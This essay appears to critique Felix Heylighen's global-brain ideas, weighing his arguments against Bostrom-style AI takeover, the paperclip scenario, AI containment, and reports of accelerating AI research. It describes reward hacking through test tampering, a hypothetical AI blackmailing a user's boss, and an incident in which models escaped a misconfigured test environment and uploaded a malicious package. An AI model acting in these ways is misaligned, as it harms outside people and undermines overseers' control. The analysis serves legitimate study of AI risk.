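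Cybernetics also offers a reason to welcome such opinions. In a 2007 paper, Heylighen argues that the Soviet economy failed because it lacked feedback, since planners gave orders and paid little attention to the results. If most people say that a technology is moving too fast, that is feedback, and treating it as a disturbance on the way to Eden would repeat the planners' mistake. Slowing down in response would add friction, which Heylighen himself advised for financial markets.

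### Is the world getting worse?

All four dangers have appeared in some form, but that doesn't show how serious they are overall. Heylighen took up this larger question in April 2026 in a blog post called "Is the world on the verge of collapse?", subtitled "Let's look at the data". In the 2021 conversation with Wilson, he had blamed much of the gloom about the world on "bad news bias". The media report wars and hurricanes, he said, while nobody notices the problems that get solved. He cited United Nations reports on human development, in which practically everything had improved every year.

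Heylighen is right that news coverage is a poor measure of the state of the world, but his example was out of date. The UN's Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, had fallen in 2020 for the first time since its records began in 1990, and it fell again in 2021. The COVID-19 pandemic caused both falls, and the index has since passed its earlier peak. The pandemic supports Heylighen's 2002 warning that easier travel would make infections potentially explosive. The recovery also supports his thinking, because it suggests that world society can absorb a severe shock, though it doesn't show that it could absorb every shock.

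### A global immune system

Heylighen writes in the abstract that a range of precautions, including a "global immune system", may pre-empt the greatest risks. He does not describe this system there, but his 2007 paper gives some idea of what it would have to do. In that paper, he treats the immune system as an organism's functional boundary and counts "internal renegades, such as tumors" as disturbances, just like invading microbes. He also says that good control requires very sensitive perception, because a problem caught early can be corrected with little effort. Applied to society, this means watching members as well as outsiders closely enough to notice trouble before it spreads.

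This is a sensible plan for computer viruses, since almost everyone agrees that they should be removed. It is much harder to apply to people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of a million accounts belong to people planning an attack, and that a detector recognizes 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 attackers and 9,999 innocent people, so about 99% of the flagged accounts will belong to innocent people. A detector that also looked for dangerous ideas would do worse, because people disagree about which ideas are dangerous.

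Heylighen sees no reason why society should not tolerate hermits, communes and others who ignore its rules, provided that they do not harm or endanger those inside, as he suggests criminals and people with mental disturbances might. The condition is reasonable, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever defines harm. Soviet psychiatrists declared political dissidents mentally ill and had them locked up. Heylighen had reason to know this history, since his collaborator Valentin Turchin was a Soviet dissident.

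Beigi and Heylighen suggest a gentler approach. They want the network to become aware of its own habits of thought, and cite the debate about redesigning social media to reduce fake news and echo chambers. Their distinction between open and closed thinking could help to separate dissent from delusion, because it depends on how a group treats new evidence rather than what it believes. A dissident who changes their mind when the facts change would pass this test, but so would an open-minded scientist designing a dangerous virus, while a harmless but closed-minded sect would fail.

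Companies already run parts of a global immune system, and one of them has caused something like an autoimmune disease, in which a defence harms what it is meant to protect. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that protects computers from attack. The update made the program try to read a twenty-first piece of data where there were only twenty, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. The software could do so much damage because it had deep access to each machine, which it needed in order to catch intruders. CrowdStrike afterwards promised to release such updates in stages, so that faults would appear on a few machines first.

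A system that could impose that kind of caution on every company would need authority over all of them, which seems to bring back the central control that the global brain was supposed to make unnecessary. Heylighen is less opposed to central control than his talk of self-organization suggests. In 2007 he wrote that a market cannot correct some of its faults, such as pollution, and needs a government to set limits from outside. He added that a separate controller is easier to inspect and improve, and that voters can replace a bad government. A worldwide immune system would need some equivalent of those voters, and it would have to let them campaign against it without treating them as a threat.

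Wilson argued that parts which adapt only to their neighbours will not reliably serve the whole, so somebody has to judge changes by their effect on the entire system. Heylighen doubted that this was always possible or desirable, because in most natural systems that effect is very difficult to know. The people in charge of a global immune system would face the same difficulty whenever they had to decide what to suppress.

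## Why does Heylighen doubt that a single AI will take over?

An authority powerful enough to run a global immune system would be close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. In "What Is a Singleton?" (2006), Bostrom defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to control the main features of its domain and put down any threat to its supremacy. A world government could be a singleton, and Bostrom thinks a good one might be useful, for example by preventing arms races. In later work, he discusses the danger that a single AI could become a singleton.

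The essay's abstract does not mention this danger. In the abstract of a later talk, Heylighen mentions superintelligent robots only as a subject of gloomy predictions that, he says, don't account for what self-organization can and cannot do. He gives his reasons for doubting that a single AI will take over in a 2012 paper and two pieces from 2026.

### The paperclip scenario

Bostrom's argument, set out most fully in *Superintelligence* (2014), starts with an AI about as good at AI research as the people who built it. It could design a better version of itself, which could design a better one still. If this took only days or weeks, the AI could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it.

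What the AI did with that lead would depend on its goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have a trivial one. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, getting smarter and acquiring more resources, help with nearly every final goal.

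The paperclip scenario, which Bostrom described in 2003, combines the two. Somebody gives a superintelligent AI the goal of making paperclips, and it turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Even without hating people, it would have reason to get rid of them, because they might switch it off and they take up land and materials it could use. Asking for only a million paperclips would not necessarily help, because the AI could never be certain that it had counted correctly and might use ever more resources to check. Bostrom chose paperclips to show that a goal harmless in itself can be disastrous when something very powerful pursues it.

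### A brain in a vat

Heylighen's 2012 paper, "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out", was a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010) that human-level AI would probably lead to AI far beyond the human level. As a precaution, Chalmers considered developing AI inside a sealed simulated world, where it could neither learn about its makers nor influence them. He recognized that the seal could not be perfect, because watching the results would let information out.

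Heylighen argued that an AI sealed off from the outside world would never become intelligent enough to need containment. He relied on embodied cognition, the view that intelligence depends on continuous sensing and acting in a real environment. In the real world, people keep finding that they were wrong in ways they did not expect, but a simulated world contains only what its programmers thought to include. He also argued that programmers cannot simply install values, because values develop through long experience of what helps and what harms. He added that a closed system that tries to improve itself will stall, and that any advance in AI will also strengthen the network of people and machines that uses it.

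Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, explained in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012) why objections of this type don't apply to their argument, which does not assume that an AI would be conscious, confined to one place or easy to separate from a body. If intelligence requires contact with the world, developers can provide cameras, robots and an Internet connection. This is a good reply to the paper's title, and developers have connected their models to the Internet. But it doesn't answer all of Heylighen's argument, because contact with the world takes time. Even a very intelligent designer can't finish a drug trial with five years of follow-up in less than five years. Such delays would slow an intelligence explosion in some fields, but they wouldn't necessarily limit how far it could go.

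Language models acquired most of their knowledge from text, without a body, which few supporters of embodied cognition would have predicted. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) replies that people with bodies produced this text. Over millennia, billions of them observed the world and condensed what they found into concepts, procedures and laws, which the models then learned. Since the models have now absorbed most of this knowledge, he expects further training on it to bring diminishing returns.

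Heylighen is probably right that the knowledge came from the network. But a single model now holds much of it, so his argument no longer shows that intelligence has to stay distributed.

### Square roots and supercompilers

Heylighen illustrates the claim that closed self-improvement stalls with a square root. Start with 100 and keep taking the square root of the result:

100 → 10 → 3.16 → 1.78 → 1.33 → 1.15 → …

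The numbers approach 1, and they would also do so if they started at a million. The system has an attractor, and feeding its output back in only brings it closer to that attractor.

His second example is a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. His collaborator Turchin invented the technique. A supercompiler can also rewrite itself. The first pass might double its speed, the second might multiply it by 1.3, and the third by only 1.1, because the earlier passes have already removed most of the waste. After three passes it would run 2 × 1.3 × 1.1 = 2.86 times as fast as the original, and further passes would add little.

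Both examples are correct, but they depend on the function that Heylighen chose. Squaring is also a closed process, and it turns 100 into 10,000 and then into 100 million. Opening the system to a steady supply of new information may raise the limit without removing it. If someone adds 5 after each square root, the numbers still level off, at about 7.8 instead of 1.

Even shrinking gains do not always imply a ceiling. The table compares three possible supercompilers. In the first, the gains keep shrinking about as fast as in Heylighen's example, in the second they shrink more slowly, and in the third they stay the same.

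| Speed-up from each pass | Total after 3 passes | After 10 | After 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.3, 1.1, 1.03, 1.01, … | 2.86 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25, 1.2, … | 4 | 11 | 100 |
| 1.1 every time | 1.33 | 2.59 | about 12,500 |

The second program has diminishing returns, but its speed still grows without limit. Each pass takes less time than the one before because the program is running faster. If the first pass takes a day, the program becomes a hundred times as fast in a little over five days. So Heylighen would have to show that the gains from AI research shrink quickly enough, and the examples cannot show that. Chalmers considered diminishing returns in 2010 and doubted that they would stop the process, because small differences in ability between human designers seem to produce large differences in what they design.

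### Is self-improvement stalling?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and it had unusually deep access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

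This counts against Heylighen's expectation, but less decisively than it may seem. A doubling is also the first step in his supercompiler series, and nobody knows yet whether the next factor will be 1.3 or something larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence would follow within a year on a naive extrapolation. The two sides disagree about whether it will compound. The outside evidence is also limited, since METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative.

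Heylighen could also point out that Anthropic is not a closed system. Its researchers run experiments, buy new chips and learn from customers. In the August 2026 paper he accepts that AI can make software more efficient, and denies only that it could gain a much deeper understanding of the outside world by working on itself. This is a reasonable defence of the 2012 claim about closed systems, but it makes the claim less useful, because none of the companies that might start an intelligence explosion plans to seal itself off.

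His argument that every advance in AI strengthens the network has a similar weakness. If people and AI together can always do more than the AI alone, the network should stay ahead, but the size of its lead matters. If people contribute 10 units of problem-solving ability and the AI contributes 1, the network has eleven times the AI's ability. If the AI contributes 1,000, the network is only 1% ahead, before subtracting what is lost to coordinating everybody. The network also benefits only if the owner shares the AI. Anthropic described its redactions as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information is sensible for a company, but Heylighen's argument depends on companies sharing their advances.

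There is better support for his view that some kinds of intelligence improve more slowly than others. He argues that computing power helps most with well-structured problems such as theorem proving and coding. It helps less with societies, markets or the weather, where reliable information soon runs out. In METR's latest survey of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found very fast progress on tasks with checkable answers. The best models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Models have more trouble with tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models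 were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This is roughly the pattern Heylighen would expect, but Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score. And an AI might not need much wisdom to be dangerous. Success at breaking into a computer, for example, is easy to check, because the intruder either gets in or doesn't. The limits on prediction also apply to the people who would have to stop the AI, so it could beat them without predicting any better than they do, just as a good poker player wins most of the money over a long evening without foreseeing the cards any better than a bad one.

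### Could a superintelligence be obsessed with paperclips?

In the August paper, Heylighen also argues against the paperclip scenario. He agrees with Bostrom that human values are too complicated to write into a program. His example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Bostrom fears that a powerful AI could therefore end up with the wrong values. Heylighen thinks that language models avoid this problem because they learn values from human writing, along with everything else they learn.

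A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a plausible next word. It will almost certainly complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with something like "wrong", because that is what people write. If asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, it will not suggest using human flesh as raw material, even if it has information on how to do so, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such models, because they learned what is true and what is good from the same texts.

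He adds that an AI that judged everything by its effect on paperclip production would be too slow to be dangerous. Classical AI had trouble with the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every consequence that might be relevant. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities. People cope because their values direct their attention to what matters. An AI that discarded all values except one would lose this guidance. It could never finish even a list of obstacles to remove, which would include rust, termites and sunspots.

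The chess example weakens Heylighen's argument. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s without examining anything like 10⁸⁸ sequences, because they only had to find better moves than their opponents. An AI seeking power would likewise only have to deal with the obstacles in its way, and could ignore the sunspots. Heylighen is right that rules of thumb for chess do not transfer to other problems. But he also credits language models with a general sense of what is relevant, and a developer could combine that sense with a narrow goal.

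Developers already do something similar. After a model has learned from text, they use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Newsroom America credits this method with the recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. If automatic tests score a model's code and the model raises its score by tampering with the tests, training will reward the tampering, even if the people whose texts the model learned from would have found the idea odd. Heylighen calls such "reward hacking" a real problem. His account of plausible next steps fits a model trained on text and human approval, but fits less well the more the training depends on results.

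In *Superintelligence*, a review with the same main title as Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) takes a position between the two. He objects that Bostrom shows that disaster is possible but often writes as if he had shown that it is likely. He also thinks the dangers come from machines built to maximize a reward, not from AI in general. As an alternative, he presents "open-ended intelligence", an idea from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of Heylighen's institute. They see intelligence as something that organizes itself and outgrows its earlier goals as it interacts closely with a changing environment.

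Much of this agrees with Heylighen, but Goertzel does not share his doubts about speed. He expects the step from human-level AI to a world-changing superintelligence to take well under 16 years, the interval in the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast. His complaint about likelihood is fair, and it applies to Heylighen too. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. Evidence that today's models usually give decent answers makes a paperclip maximizer less likely, but not impossible. Blaming a particular design is also reassuring only if nobody uses it, and reward now plays a large part in how companies train their best models.

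### Danger without desire

In March 2026, Heylighen gave a more basic reason not to worry in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient*. A large language model (LLM) does nothing until someone prompts it, so he compares it to a hammer lying on a table. Organisms, by contrast, are autopoietic, or self-producing: they must constantly rebuild their own parts or die. Some things are therefore good or bad for them, and in his view this is where feelings and goals come from. A chatbot that says it wants to stay switched on is repeating a way of talking that it learned from stories.

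The August paper adds an argument from selection. Evolution favoured organisms that competed for resources, which is why people and other social animals fight over rank, but companies and users select AI systems for usefulness. Heylighen expects this to make the systems submissive, to the point of flattering their users, so he sees no reason for them to seek power.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea supports the distinction in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026). He argues that AI agents currently act for purposes that others impose on them, whereas living things have their own. But he doesn't think that only biology could produce such purposes. He thinks AI could develop in that direction and sees "tiny hints of that already".

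Even if both are right about today's systems, the conclusion about safety doesn't follow. Muehlhauser and Salamon pointed out in 2012 that a chess program pursues a win without being conscious, and a program could pursue a more harmful goal in the same way. Bostrom's argument requires only that an AI have a task that would go better with more power, not that it enjoy power or fear death. Heylighen comes close to conceding this when he imagines an AI that tries to save its user's job by digging up material to blackmail the boss, although nobody asked it to and it has nothing to gain. He trusts guardrails (training to refuse unethical steps) to prevent obvious cases, but admits that people can get around them.

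The hammer is also a poor comparison for an AI agent, because a hammer stops when the carpenter does. An agent can start on a task that would take a person more than a day after one instruction, and the software around it keeps prompting the model with the results of its last action. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the Internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

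These incidents were far from a takeover, and they fit Heylighen's view in one respect, since the models were carrying out an assigned task and showed no sign of wanting anything for themselves. But they caused damage without any such wish. The incidents also recall the title of his 2012 paper, "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out". The models got out of their test environment because someone had left it open, and they kept behaving as if they were still inside it.

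A lack of inner goals would still remove some dangers. An AI without a drive to survive has no lasting reason to resist being replaced between tasks, or to conspire with other AIs against people. It would still be dangerous if someone told it to seize power, and an obedient AI might suit that person better than one with goals of its own.

Heylighen's test for purposes also implies that the global brain should have a drive to maintain itself, even if no AI inside it does. World society, which he described as a superorganism in 2007, has the self-producing property that chatbots lack. Schneider (2024), in *The Emergence of Planetary-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, likewise expects global brain networks to evolve goals and behave like agents. Heylighen could answer that selfishness comes from competition, and that a planet-wide superorganism has no rivals. However, it might still sacrifice individual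 people to maintain itself, because they are its components and organisms replace their components all the time.
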